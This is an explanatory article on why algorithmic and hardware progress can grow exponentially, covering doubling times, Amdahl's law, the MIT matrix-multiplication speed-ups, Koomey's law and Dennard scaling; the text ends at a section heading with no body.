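# Why algorithmic progress can be exponential, and how it compares with the doubling of computing hardware

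## What does it mean for performance to grow exponentially?

A computer can do a job faster if engineers build a better machine or someone finds a better algorithm. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning data into a result. Long division is one, and so is the method a mapping program uses to find the shortest route. Two algorithms can give the same answer but need very different numbers of steps. A task's compute is the number of elementary calculations it uses. People often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part.

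People describe progress in both hardware and algorithms as exponential. Moore's law is the observed doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The chip maker Gordon Moore put the interval at one year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and lengthened it to about two years in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Koomey's law is the observed doubling of the computations a machine performs per unit of energy. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found a doubling about every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, though the pace has been slower since about 2000. For algorithms, a much-quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to train a language model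 (a program that learns from text to predict words) to a given standard has halved roughly every 8 months.

Performance here means performance on a fixed task. It is either the amount of time, energy or compute needed to get a given result, or the inverse, the number of such results that a given amount produces. Whether needing less for each result also leads to better results is a separate question.

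### The same amount or the same percentage

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. For example, a machine that completes 100 runs of a job per hour and gains 50 runs per hour every year will reach 150 after one year, 200 after two and 600 after ten. If it instead gains 50 per cent every year, it will also reach 150 after one year, so the two kinds of growth can't yet be told apart. It will then reach 225 after two years and nearly 5,800 after ten.

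Exponential growth has the form x = C × a^t, where C is the starting value, t is the number of periods and a is a constant greater than 1. Each value is the previous one multiplied by a. *Stories for exponential growth* (VipulNaik, 2014) explains that this happens whenever the change in a quantity is proportional to its current level. For example, savings at a fixed rate of interest grow exponentially because a larger balance earns more interest.

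The definition of exponential growth doesn't require it to be fast, and Cook (2008), in *Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means*, points out that it can be excruciatingly slow. A bank account at 1 per cent interest, the example in University of Maryland's *“Exponential” is not always “fast”* (2007), grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Everyday usage differs, and Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends recording "an extremely rapid increase" as one of the word's senses. That sense is fine in conversation but doesn't help with the present question.

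The usual way to check for exponential growth is to plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives log x = log C + t × log a, a straight line with slope log a. According to the Biology Project's *The Logarithmic Scale*, a straight line on such a chart means exponential growth, a curve that bends downward means growth slower than exponential, and one that bends upward means growth faster than exponential. Moore drew his 1965 graph this way, though Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) notes that he had only a handful of points to plot.

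The chart also helps distinguish exponential growth from a single large jump, which are easy to confuse with algorithms. Suppose that in 2015 programmers replaced a method with one ten times as fast, and that they changed nothing else between 2010 and 2020. On a logarithmic scale, the record is a flat line, a step up and another flat line. Average growth over the decade is 26 per cent a year, but performance did not grow by 26 per cent in any year, and the average gives no reason to expect 26 per cent in 2021. The Laboratorium's *Today’s Usage Gripe* (2006) makes the general point that with only a "before" and an "after", almost any mathematical function fits as well as an exponential.

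Transistor counts (transistors are the switches on a chip) provide better evidence of steady growth. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, or one doubling every 2.03 years. Those two numbers would give the same doubling time even if the whole increase had happened in 1990. The evidence that growth was steady comes from the years in between, whose values lie along a straight line on the logarithmic chart.

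### Converting between rates

An exponential rate can be given as a doubling time, a factor per year, a percentage or a factor per decade, and each form can be converted into the others. If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. Koomey's doubling time of 1.57 years therefore means growth by a factor of about 1.55, or 55 per cent, a year. A doubling time of 8 months, or two thirds of a year, gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Conversely, the doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor.

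A popular shortcut for estimating doubling time is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. This works well for bank interest, but not for growth as fast as that of algorithmic progress. At 183 per cent a year, it gives a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of the correct 8.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor per decade | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 | about 33,000 | Training efficiency of language models |
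| 9 months | 2.5 | about 10,000 | New AI computing capacity |
| 1 year | 2 | 1,024 | Moore's law, 1965 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 | Popular version of Moore's law |
| 1.57 years | 1.55 | 83 | Koomey's law, 1946 to 2009 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 32 | Moore's law, 1975 |
| 2.6 years | 1.31 | 14 | Koomey's law after 2000 |

The decade column is only arithmetic, and for the faster rates it is not a forecast, but it shows how much seemingly small differences in doubling time matter. Computing performance is often said to double every 18 months, though according to Koomey and colleagues Moore never stated this. That rate is equivalent to a hundredfold gain per decade, which Cook remarks sounds more impressive. Lengthening the doubling time by six months, to the figure Moore actually gave in 1975, reduces the gain per decade by two thirds. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*,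 Koomey re-analysed the data after 2000 and found that the doubling time had slowed to 2.6 years, which reduces the gain per decade from 83-fold to 14-fold. The 9-month figure is more recent and comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the computing capacity added worldwide for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It doesn't measure efficiency, because it reflects growth in how much hardware manufacturers sell as well as improvements in the hardware.

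The uncertainty also looks different depending on whether the rate is given in months or as a yearly factor. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months around the 8-month estimate. As yearly factors, the same interval runs from 64 times down to about 1.5 times, or from a rate without precedent in computing to one a little slower than Koomey's law.

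Two rates that agree after conversion may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for large language models: a halving every 8 months, a gain of 4 times a year and a gain of 3 times a year. Converted to halving times, they are close, at 8, 6 and about 7½ months. But two of them concern the cost of training a model and the other the cost of running one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

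### Seconds per run, runs per hour

Even with good data and a correct conversion, whether growth counts as exponential can depend on which quantity is measured. If a job takes 100 seconds and programmers cut 10 seconds from it every year, the improvement is linear in seconds per run. In runs per hour, the gains get larger each year, as the left half of the table shows. The right half shows a job whose running time falls by 10 per cent each year instead.

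| Year | Loses 10 seconds a year: seconds per run | Runs per hour | Rise on year before | Loses 10% a year: seconds per run | Runs per hour | Rise on year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 | | 100 | 36 | |
| 1 | 90 | 40 | 11% | 90 | 40 | 11% |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 81 | 44 | 11% |
| 5 | 50 | 72 | 20% | 59 | 61 | 11% |
| 8 | 20 | 180 | 50% | 43 | 84 | 11% |
| 9 | 10 | 360 | 100% | 39 | 93 | 11% |
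| 10 | 0 | no finite value | | 35 | 103 | 11% |

For the job that gets 10 seconds shorter each year, the annual growth in runs per hour starts at 11 per cent and climbs to 100 per cent. That is faster than exponential, so the curve would bend upward on a logarithmic chart. It cannot last, because by the tenth year the job would take no time at all. Someone who saw only the runs per hour might report accelerating progress, even though the programmers had saved the same 10 seconds each year.

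The job whose time per run falls by 10 per cent a year also completes a constant percentage more runs per hour each year, so its improvement is exponential by either measure. In general, if the compute needed for a result halves every 8 months, the number of results per unit of compute doubles every 8 months. This is why people can say either that the compute for a task has halved or that the algorithm is twice as good.

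Switching between a quantity and its inverse misleads people outside computing too. In experiments described in Duke Today's *Gallons Per Mile Makes More Sense* (2008), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll asked people to compare improvements in cars' fuel efficiency. Most thought that going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon would save more fuel over 10,000 miles than going from 18 to 28, but the first change saves 94 gallons and the second saves 198. The runs per hour in the table can mislead in the same way, because the 4 extra runs gained in the first year and the 180 gained in the ninth both come from saving 10 seconds per run.

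### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that algorithms improve exponentially is usually making three claims at once, and they need separate evidence.

One is that a single advance multiplies performance. An algorithmic advance is a change in method that lets the same hardware do the same task with less work. The claim is that such a change typically removes a proportion of the work, as in the right half of the table, rather than a fixed number of seconds. If so, two advances that each halve the work will together cut it to a quarter, provided the second still halves what the first leaves.

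Even if each advance multiplies performance, performance may not grow by a steady percentage each year. Suppose every advance doubles performance but takes twice as long to find as the last. The first takes one year, the next two, then four, then eight. Performance reaches 2 times its starting level in year 1, 4 times in year 3, 8 times in year 7 and 16 times in year 15. Those points lie on a straight line on ordinary graph paper, so the growth is linear.

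A further claim is that the growth can continue. How long it can do so depends on headroom, the factor by which a technology could still improve before it meets a known limit. If a program takes ten billion steps and that number halves exactly every year, after 33 years only about one step will be left, and the halving must stop. A thousandfold headroom allows only ten doublings, which at 8 months each would last less than seven years. VipulNaik thinks that improvements that multiply together can explain roughly exponential growth, but agrees that nobody can improve an algorithm indefinitely and speaks only of exponential growth over a range of time.

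Moore's 1975 paper on chips shows why exponential growth may not continue at the same rate. The number of components per chip had doubled about every year since 1959, growing roughly 65,000-fold. Moore split this growth into three factors that multiply: about 20 from larger chips, about 32 from finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so from better design of circuits and devices. He judged that better design could contribute at most another factor of four, while the other two contributions could continue much as before. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

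## Why does one algorithmic advance multiply performance instead of adding to it?

Moore could split the growth in components per chip into factors because the number of components is the chip's area multiplied by their density. A chip with twice the area and twice the density holds four times as many components. A program's running time is often a product too. Programs spend much of their time in loops, which are sets of instructions that they repeat, and one loop often sits inside another.

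Suppose a delivery firm's program compares 500 routes for each of 1,000 customers, which takes 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 steps. If a programmer finds that a fifth of the customers need no comparison, the total falls by a fifth, to 400,000. Ruling out a fifth of the routes instead has the same effect. With both changes, the program takes 800 × 400 = 320,000 steps, or 64 per cent of the original number. VipulNaik used the general form of this example, in which each step of an outer loop calls an inner loop, to answer a critic.

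The second change saves 80,000 steps, compared with 100,000 for the first, because the first already removed some of the work the second would have cut. The second still removes a fifth of the steps that remained after the first. An advance's multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Each change has a multiplier of 1.25, so their combined multiplier is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56.

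The gains multiply only if the two changes don't interfere. If the program mostly skips customers with few routes to compare, it saves less than a fifth of the work. If both changes remove some of the same steps, the combined gain is smaller than the product, as researchers have found with some advances in AI training.

The same reasoning can apply outside software. VipulNaik quotes Ben Kuhn's comment that the cost of reading DNA depends on factors such as how many times a laboratory must read the same stretch, how long each round takes and how much DNA each round needs. If these factors multiply, improving each in turn by the same proportion makes the amount of DNA read per dollar grow exponentially. Kuhn expects only linear improvement when costs add up instead.

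VipulNaik gives the example of linear programming, a family of methods for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest mix of ingredients that meets a nutritional standard. These methods use other algorithms as steps. The most time-critical step repeatedly solves systems of equations, so a faster way of solving them speeds up every repetition.

### Steps in sequence

Many programs also run in stages, one after another. A program might read a file, clean the data, analyse them, draw a chart and save the result. If each stage takes 20 seconds, the times add up to 100 seconds. The table compares this program with another 100-second program whose running time is the product of five nested factors. In both cases, programmers cut each of the five parts by 20 per cent, one at a time.

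| Parts improved | Nested: time left | Nested: speed-up | In sequence: time left | In sequence: speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 seconds | 1.25 | 96 seconds | 1.04 |
| 2 | 64 seconds | 1.56 | 92 seconds | 1.09 |
| 3 | 51 seconds | 1.95 | 88 seconds | 1.14 |
| 4 | 41 seconds | 2.44 | 84 seconds | 1.19 |
| 5 | 33 seconds | 3.05 | 80 seconds | 1.25 |

The nested program becomes about three times as fast, because 0.8^5 is about 0.33. The sequential program becomes only 1.25 times as fast, because each improvement saves 4 seconds and doesn't speed up the other stages.

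Kuhn's contrast between exponential and linear improvement holds only for one pass through the stages. If the programmers make a second pass and cut each 16-second stage by another 20 per cent, the total falls from 80 seconds to 64. Each pass multiplies performance by 1.25, so passes made at a steady rate would still produce exponential growth, but it would take five advances to achieve what one achieves in the nested program.

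Most real programs combine the two patterns, and VipulNaik describes their running time as a sum of products, such as ab + cd. Suppose that ab takes 60 seconds and cd takes 40. Cutting a by 20 per cent reduces the total from 100 seconds to 88. To reduce it to 80, programmers can cut one factor in each product by 20 per cent, or leave cd alone and cut a by a third. The total falls by the average of the cuts, weighted by how much time each product takes.

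### Amdahl's law

Sequential stages cause more trouble when programmers can improve some of them but not others. Let p be the share of the original running time that an advance affects, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up that share. If the original time is 1, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the affected part now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

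For the first improvement to the five-stage program, p is 0.2 and s is 1.25, so the speed-up is 1 / (0.8 + 0.16), or 1.04, as in the table. Making s larger helps less and less. Even if the stage took no time, the speed-up would be only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

This formula is Amdahl's law, which Leiserson's *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* traces to Gene Amdahl in 1967. Textbooks often present it as a rule about parallel computing, in which several processors share a job. In James Madison University's version, p is the share of the program that can run in parallel, and the number of processors replaces s. That version assumes that dividing up the work takes no extra time, so it gives an upper limit on the speedup. In Indiana University's course notes, the law covers any computation that runs at one speed for part of the work and at another speed for the rest, so it applies to a better algorithm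 as well as to extra processors.

The law caps the gain at 1 / (1 − p) as long as the rest of the program stays the same. If a 100-second program spends 90 seconds on a calculation and 10 reading data, a series of advances that each halve the calculation time will cut the total to 55 seconds, then 32.5, then about 21 and then about 16. Each advance doubles the speed of the calculation, but the whole program speeds up by factors of only 1.82, 1.69, 1.53 and 1.36. It can never run more than ten times as fast as it did at first unless somebody also speeds up the reading.

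In the nested loops, by contrast, the program does all its counted work inside the inner loop. An advance that shortens the inner loop therefore affects the whole running time, so p is 1 and the formula reduces to speed-up = s. This is the special case of Amdahl's law in which an advance multiplies the whole program's performance by s.

The share p can also change with the size of the job. Suppose a program takes n steps to read n records and n² steps to compare every record with every other. With 10 records, faster comparisons can make the program at most 11 times as fast. With 1,000 records, they can make it up to 1,001 times as fast, because reading takes only about a thousandth of the time. For large inputs, VipulNaik therefore counts only the terms that dominate the total.

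### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

VipulNaik's account deals with a fixed, large input, as the reply to the critic makes clear. It also notes that, besides improving the existing factors, a new algorithm can change how fast the number of steps grows with input size. This is the source of some of the largest gains in computing.

Sorting is the standard example. A simple method compares each item in a list with all the others, which takes about n² steps for n items. A better method starts with single items, merges them into sorted pairs, merges the pairs into sorted fours and continues until it has one list. The sorted lists double in length each round, so the method needs log₂ n rounds. Each round passes once over all n items, so the total is about n log₂ n steps.

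| Items to sort | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 billion billion | about 30 billion | about 33 million |

How much better the second method is depends on the size of the list. It is a scale-dependent advance, meaning that its multiplier changes with the size of the problem or the amount of compute used. This complicates any record of progress. If faster computers lead people to sort a million items where they used to sort a thousand, the measured benefit of the better method rises from 100 times to 50,000 times, although nobody has improved the method.

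The table also assumes that every step takes the same amount of time. If each step of the better method took ten times as long, it would be about three times slower than the simple method on 10 items, but still 10 times faster on 1,000 and 5,000 times faster on a million. A method with a better growth rate is always faster on large enough inputs, but sometimes those inputs are larger than any that people use.

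Matrix multiplication shows how far away that point can be. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. For square matrices with n rows, the standard method needs n³ multiplications, so doubling n means eight times the work. If each matrix is cut into quarters, the full product takes eight products of half-size matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller quarters reduces the growth rate from n³ to about n^2.81.

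Doubling the size of the matrices therefore improves Strassen's advantage by a factor of only 8/7, or about 14 per cent. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* timed simple versions of both methods and found that each doubling increased the running time roughly as expected, sevenfold for Strassen's method and eightfold for the standard one. The simple Strassen program would overtake the simple standard one at about 4,096 rows. To overtake the highly tuned routine in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, it would need matrices with about 10^16 rows, far more than any computer could store. But a better implementation lets Strassen's method overtake at a smaller size. D'Alberto (2023), in *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster*, found that Strassen's original method was still the top choice on modern graphics processors.

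### Multiplying matrices 50,000 times faster

NumPy's large lead comes from careful programming, which can make a program much faster without changing its growth rate. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) gives the best-known demonstration. It starts with a four-line matrix multiplication in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run. Rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times as fast, and all the changes together made it 62,806 times as fast (Mytton, *Paper notes*).

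Schardl (2023), a co-author of the paper, describes each stage of the version MIT uses in teaching in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. This version multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Its timings differ somewhat from those in *Science*, and the total speed-up is 53,292-fold.

| Version | Running time in seconds | Speed-up over previous version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | |
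| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | Language |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | Language |
| Reordered loops | 178 | 6.5 | Order of steps, to suit memory |
| Compiler optimisation | 55 | 3.3 | Translation into machine instructions |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 | Use of many processor cores |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 | Order of steps, to suit memory |
| Automatic vectorisation | 0.70 | 1.9 | Several numbers per instruction |
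| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | Several numbers per instruction |

Schardl's slides list a speed-up of 1.4 for the divide-and-conquer version, but the running times on the same slides give 2.3, and only 2.3 is consistent with the total.

Every version performs the same 4,096³ multiplications, about 69 billion, so the multiplier for the whole sequence is 1 when counted in FLOP, even though the last version finishes more than 50,000 times sooner than the first. The early versions left most of the machine idle. The Python program ran at less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the processors' peak speed, and the last version reached 42 per cent, so further tuning of this kind could gain at most another factor of 2.4 on that machine. Strassen's method, which isn't in the sequence, would have reduced the number of multiplications.

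Two of the stages do change the procedure, so they come closest to being algorithmic. The first reorders the loops. A computer fetches data from its main memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. Lecture slides from UC Riverside show that the original loop order made the program jump 4,096 entries ahead for each new number from one of the matrices, so it used little of each block it fetched. The second is divide-and-conquer, which splits the matrices into quarters until the pieces are small enough for the cache. It still computes all eight half-size products, so it saves time on fetching data but not on arithmetic. Together these two stages account for a factor of about 15. The remaining factor of about 3,500 comes from changes in language, compiler settings, parallel processing and vector instructions.

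Sources differ on which gains count as algorithmic. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a similar test, in which NumPy multiplied two matrices with 1,000 rows more than 3,000 times as fast as plain Python loops, and credits the gain largely to algorithms. The summary of *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) instead lists "tailoring software to hardware features" under software engineering and keeps new algorithms as a separate category. The second approach is more useful for comparing algorithms with hardware, because gains from tailoring depend on both.

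The speed-ups in the table multiply to the total by construction. Each figure is the previous running time divided by the new one, so the product must equal the first time divided by the last. The same change might give a different factor in a different order or on a different machine. When Schardl moved to newer hardware, automatic vectorisation gave a speed-up of only 1.2, down from 1.9, while a more thorough rewrite by hand gave a further 15.9. The gain from switching from Python to C also varies. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) found a factor of 237, about five times the figure in *Science*.

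Schardl's results also illustrate Amdahl's law. The rewritten program copies blocks of each matrix into small buffers so that the processor can read the numbers in order. Once Schardl had sped up the arithmetic, this copying took a noticeable share of the time, even though the copying time for a block of size S grows only as S², while the arithmetic time grows as S³.

Amarasinghe (2022) warns in *Bentley Rules for Optimizing Work* that less work doesn't automatically mean less time, and another of Schardl's experiments supports this. Schardl wrote a version that used slightly fewer instructions and half as many reads from the fastest cache. It took 0.063 seconds, while the version it was meant to beat took 0.052, because it relied on a type of instruction that only one part of each processor core could carry out.

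### Improvements that other things build on

*Why technology usually improves exponentially* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that gains compound in technology generally because an improvement applies to everything that people build on top of it. For example, if a better process raises American steel output by 1 per cent, producers get an extra 800,000 tons. A second 1 per cent improvement adds 808,000 tons, because it also applies to the output that the first one added.

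A defender of this view can also point out that savings that don't grow with scale are hard to find. Most ways of saving a chip factory $500,000 would save it more as it expanded. A one-time grant or supplier discount would save a fixed amount, but few companies could rely on these for decades of progress.

A new voltage regulator, a circuit that keeps the power supply steady, is a harder case if it uses one microwatt less than the old one, because the saving looks fixed. The argument that it still multiplies performance is that manufacturers will put the regulator into many devices, and that if someone later cuts the power use of all transistors by 1 per cent, the regulator will benefit too, much as a deposit earns interest.

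The first part of this reply is right about the total energy saved, but the number of devices doesn't affect the efficiency of each one. If a device uses one watt, the regulator improves it by one part in a million, whether the manufacturer sells ten or ten billion. The comparison with interest is also misleading, because the later 1 per cent cut reduces the new regulator's saving from 1 microwatt to 0.99. As with the delivery program, the proportion saved stays the same after later improvements, and here it is tiny.

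Some software improvements also save a fixed amount of time. Suppose a program takes 2 seconds to start and a hundredth of a second to process each record. One programmer halves the start-up time, and another halves the time per record.

| Records | Original time | With faster start-up | With faster processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 seconds | 2 seconds (1.5 times as fast) | 2.5 seconds (1.2 times as fast) |
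| 1,000,000 | 10,002 seconds | 10,001 seconds (almost no change) | 5,002 seconds (2 times as fast) |

The faster start-up is the better advance for the small job, but it makes almost no difference to the large one, because the program starts only once however many records it handles. The LessWrong argument works for the time per record because that saving repeats with every record. It works for the start-up time only if people run the program many times, and even then a single large job is barely faster.

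Layers of software support the argument more strongly, because their inefficiencies multiply. Programmers often adapt an existing program instead of writing one from scratch, for instance by using a general speech recogniser to detect only "yes" and "no". In *Science*, Leiserson and colleagues warn about stacking such shortcuts. According to MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, if each layer is 80 per cent as efficient as a purpose-built solution, twenty layers make the code about 100 times less efficient than it could be, though the calculation gives 87. Replacing any one layer with a purpose-built one would make the whole stack 1.25 times as fast.

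Most programs rely on shared code for only part of their work, so they get only part of the benefit when it improves. If a matrix library doubles in speed, a program that spends 90 per cent of its time in the library becomes 1.82 times as fast, but one that spends 10 per cent there becomes only 1.05 times as fast. Some improvements also fail to carry over when the layer beneath them, such as the hardware, changes. MIT's lecturers tuned their fastest version for a machine on which it took 0.39 seconds, against about 0.30 for the best runs of Intel's own library. On the newer machine, it took about 0.12 seconds and Intel's library took 0.06, so it went from taking 1.3 times as long as the library to taking twice as long.

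## Why did computing hardware keep doubling, and what did Koomey argue?

MIT's matrix program ran about three times as fast on the newer machine with no extra work by the programmers, although its speed relative to Intel's library fell. For most of the history of computing, people who bought a new machine could expect a gain like this every few years. They could also expect each calculation to use less electricity, which is the trend Koomey's law describes.

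### Measuring computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and colleagues divided the number of computations a machine could perform in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours of electricity it used in that hour. Most of their performance figures came from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus. Their electricity figures came from measurements of real machines, some from surveys Martin Weik published between 1955 and 1964. The team made other measurements itself, at places including Microsoft's computer archives, a national laboratory and the basement of Koomey's in-laws (Koomey 2010, *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*).

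The record starts in 1946 with ENIAC, an electronic computer built from vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch a current on and off.

| Machines | Period | Doubling time | Gain per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | 1946 to 2009 | 1.57 years | 83-fold |
| Vacuum-tube computers | 1946 to 1958 | 1.35 years | 170-fold |
| Personal computers | 1975 to 2009 | 1.52 years | 96-fold |

At the overall rate, efficiency doubled about 40 times in 63 years, a gain of roughly a trillionfold. PC performance doubled every 1.5 years, almost exactly as fast as efficiency. A new PC therefore did far more work than an old one but drew about the same power at full load.

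Few computers run at full load for long, though. Koomey and colleagues note that servers in ordinary businesses come close to full load only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, and desktops and laptops usually even less. Suppose a server draws 200 watts at full load for a tenth of the day and 100 watts while idle for the rest. If engineers double its efficiency at full load, so that it does the same work on 100 watts, its daily electricity use falls by only 9 per cent. If they halve its idle power instead, its electricity use falls by 41 per cent, but its computations per kilowatt-hour at full load don't change.

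Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip maker AMD later found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at full load between 2008 and 2016. Koomey's law is therefore a poor guide to electricity bills. It more closely tracks the energy needed for the calculations themselves, but the measurements also include losses in power supplies and the electricity used by disk drives, which don't necessarily improve at the same rate as chips.

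### The argument for further doubling

Koomey and colleagues also explained the trend and expected it to continue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Making a transistor smaller makes it faster, cheaper and more economical with energy, all at once.
2. Manufacturers keep making transistors smaller because they want cheaper chips.
3. Computers are still very far from the least energy that physics allows.
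4. Efficiency should therefore keep doubling about every year and a half.

The paper says that lower cost per transistor drove the shrinking, and only implies that competition between manufacturers makes the lower cost so hard to ignore. Moore had explained in 1965 that, for a simple circuit, the cost per component falls almost in proportion as a manufacturer fits more components onto the same piece of silicon. Beyond some point, defects ruin so many of the more complex chips that the cost rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component.

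To keep making transistors cheaper by shrinking them, manufacturers also had to reduce their power use, even if energy efficiency wasn't the main goal. If engineers halve a transistor's area but leave its power use unchanged, the same patch of silicon holds twice as many transistors and gives off twice as much heat. After a few rounds of shrinking, nobody could cool the chip.

The claim about physical limits goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman, who discussed reducing energy loss in a Tokyo lecture, *The Computing Machines in the Future* (Feynman, 1985). In a passage quoted by Bieberich (2025), Feynman blames the need for cooling on "very poor engineering" and denies that it is fundamental. According to Koomey and colleagues, he estimated that computers that use electrons for switching could in theory become 10^11 times as efficient as the machines of 1985. By 2009 efficiency had improved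 by a factor of about 4 × 10^4, which left a factor of about 2.5 million. At one doubling every 1.57 years, reaching the limit would take another 33 years from 2009.

In his 2010 slides, Koomey predicts large further gains if trends in chips continue for five to ten years. The 2011 paper expresses more confidence about efficiency, and suggests that the industry could beat the historical rate if it made efficiency a priority. But it also says that continued growth in performance depends on innovation as significant as the move from one processor core per chip to several.

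### Dennard scaling

Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out precise rules for how transistors of the type modern chips use improve in several ways at once as they shrink. Engineers now call these rules Dennard scaling, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives a short derivation.

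Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a chip's circuits, and the voltage that powers them, by k. Each gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, then takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on a chip of the same size at roughly the same cost. Each gate also switches k times as fast.

The energy used each time a gate switches is proportional to C × V². Here V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance, which measures how much electric charge the gate has to move for each volt. Capacitance is proportional to the length of the wires, so it falls by a factor of k. The voltage also falls by k, so its square falls by k². Multiplying the two gives

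energy per switch: (1/k) × (1/k²) = 1/k³.

The power used by each unit of area is the number of gates in it, times the energy per switch, times the number of switches per second:

power per unit area: k² × (1/k³) × k = 1.

The chip therefore gives off no more heat than before, although it has more gates and they run faster. k is typically about 1.4, or √2, for each new generation of manufacturing technology. The table shows the effects of shrinking the dimensions by this factor, both when engineers can also lower the voltage and when they can't.

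| Quantity | Rule | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per unit area | k² | 2 | 2 |
| Switching speed | k | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Energy per switch | 1/k³ | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the voltage falling, each switch uses 2.8 times less energy with each new generation, so efficiency doubles one and a half times per generation. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, puts the interval between generations at about three years in the 1970s and 1980s and two years later on. Dennard scaling would therefore double efficiency every 2 years at first and every 1.33 years later. The measured doubling time for personal computers, 1.52 years, lies between the two.

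This agreement is partly luck, because chip makers often departed from Dennard's rules. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the industry kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the width of the finest features fell from 2 micrometres to 0.5, a factor of 4. If voltage had fallen in proportion, the energy per switch would have dropped by a factor of 4³, or 64. At a constant voltage, shrinking alone would have reduced it only by a factor of 4.

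Much of the difference came from manufacturers' move in the 1980s to CMOS circuits, which draw a large current only for the brief moment when they switch. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type, a one-time gain that did not come from further shrinking.

Voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to about 1.3 volts at 0.13 micrometres. The formula gives a 57-fold reduction in energy per switch over this period, which lasted less than a decade. Chips still ran hotter, because designers roughly doubled clock speeds each generation, while faster gates alone would have allowed an increase by a factor of 1.4. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per unit area rose about 30-fold, mainly because of such efforts to increase performance.

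Dennard scaling explains why shrinking transistors could improve speed, cost and energy use together, but it doesn't by itself explain why efficiency grew exponentially at such a steady rate for so long.

### Components are not efficiency

Moore's 1965 rate was a doubling every year in the number of components per chip. People sometimes mistakenly apply that rate to the efficiency of hardware, for which Koomey gave a different rate.

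The three factors in Moore's 1975 breakdown help explain why the two trends can differ. Larger chips hold more components but don't reduce the energy each one uses. Moore called the contribution of better design "cleverness", which Mollick (2006) describes as designing circuits that use more of the chip's space. Designers had gradually replaced the gaps and connections between components with more working components.

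Dennard's rules apply only to the part that came from finer lines. Finer lines increased density 32-fold between 1959 and 1975, so k was √32, or about 5.7. If voltage had fallen in proportion, the energy per switch would have dropped by a factor of 5.7³, or about 180. That is seven and a half doublings of efficiency in a period when the number of components doubled sixteen times.

The breakdown also let Moore make a better forecast than he could have made from the trend line alone. The densest memory chip of 1975 already used almost all of its area, so cleverer design could add little more density. But the narrowest lines were still 5 micrometres wide, and Moore saw no basic obstacle to making them finer, down to at least 1 micrometre. That would allow another gain in density about as large as the last one.

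### A trend older than the transistor

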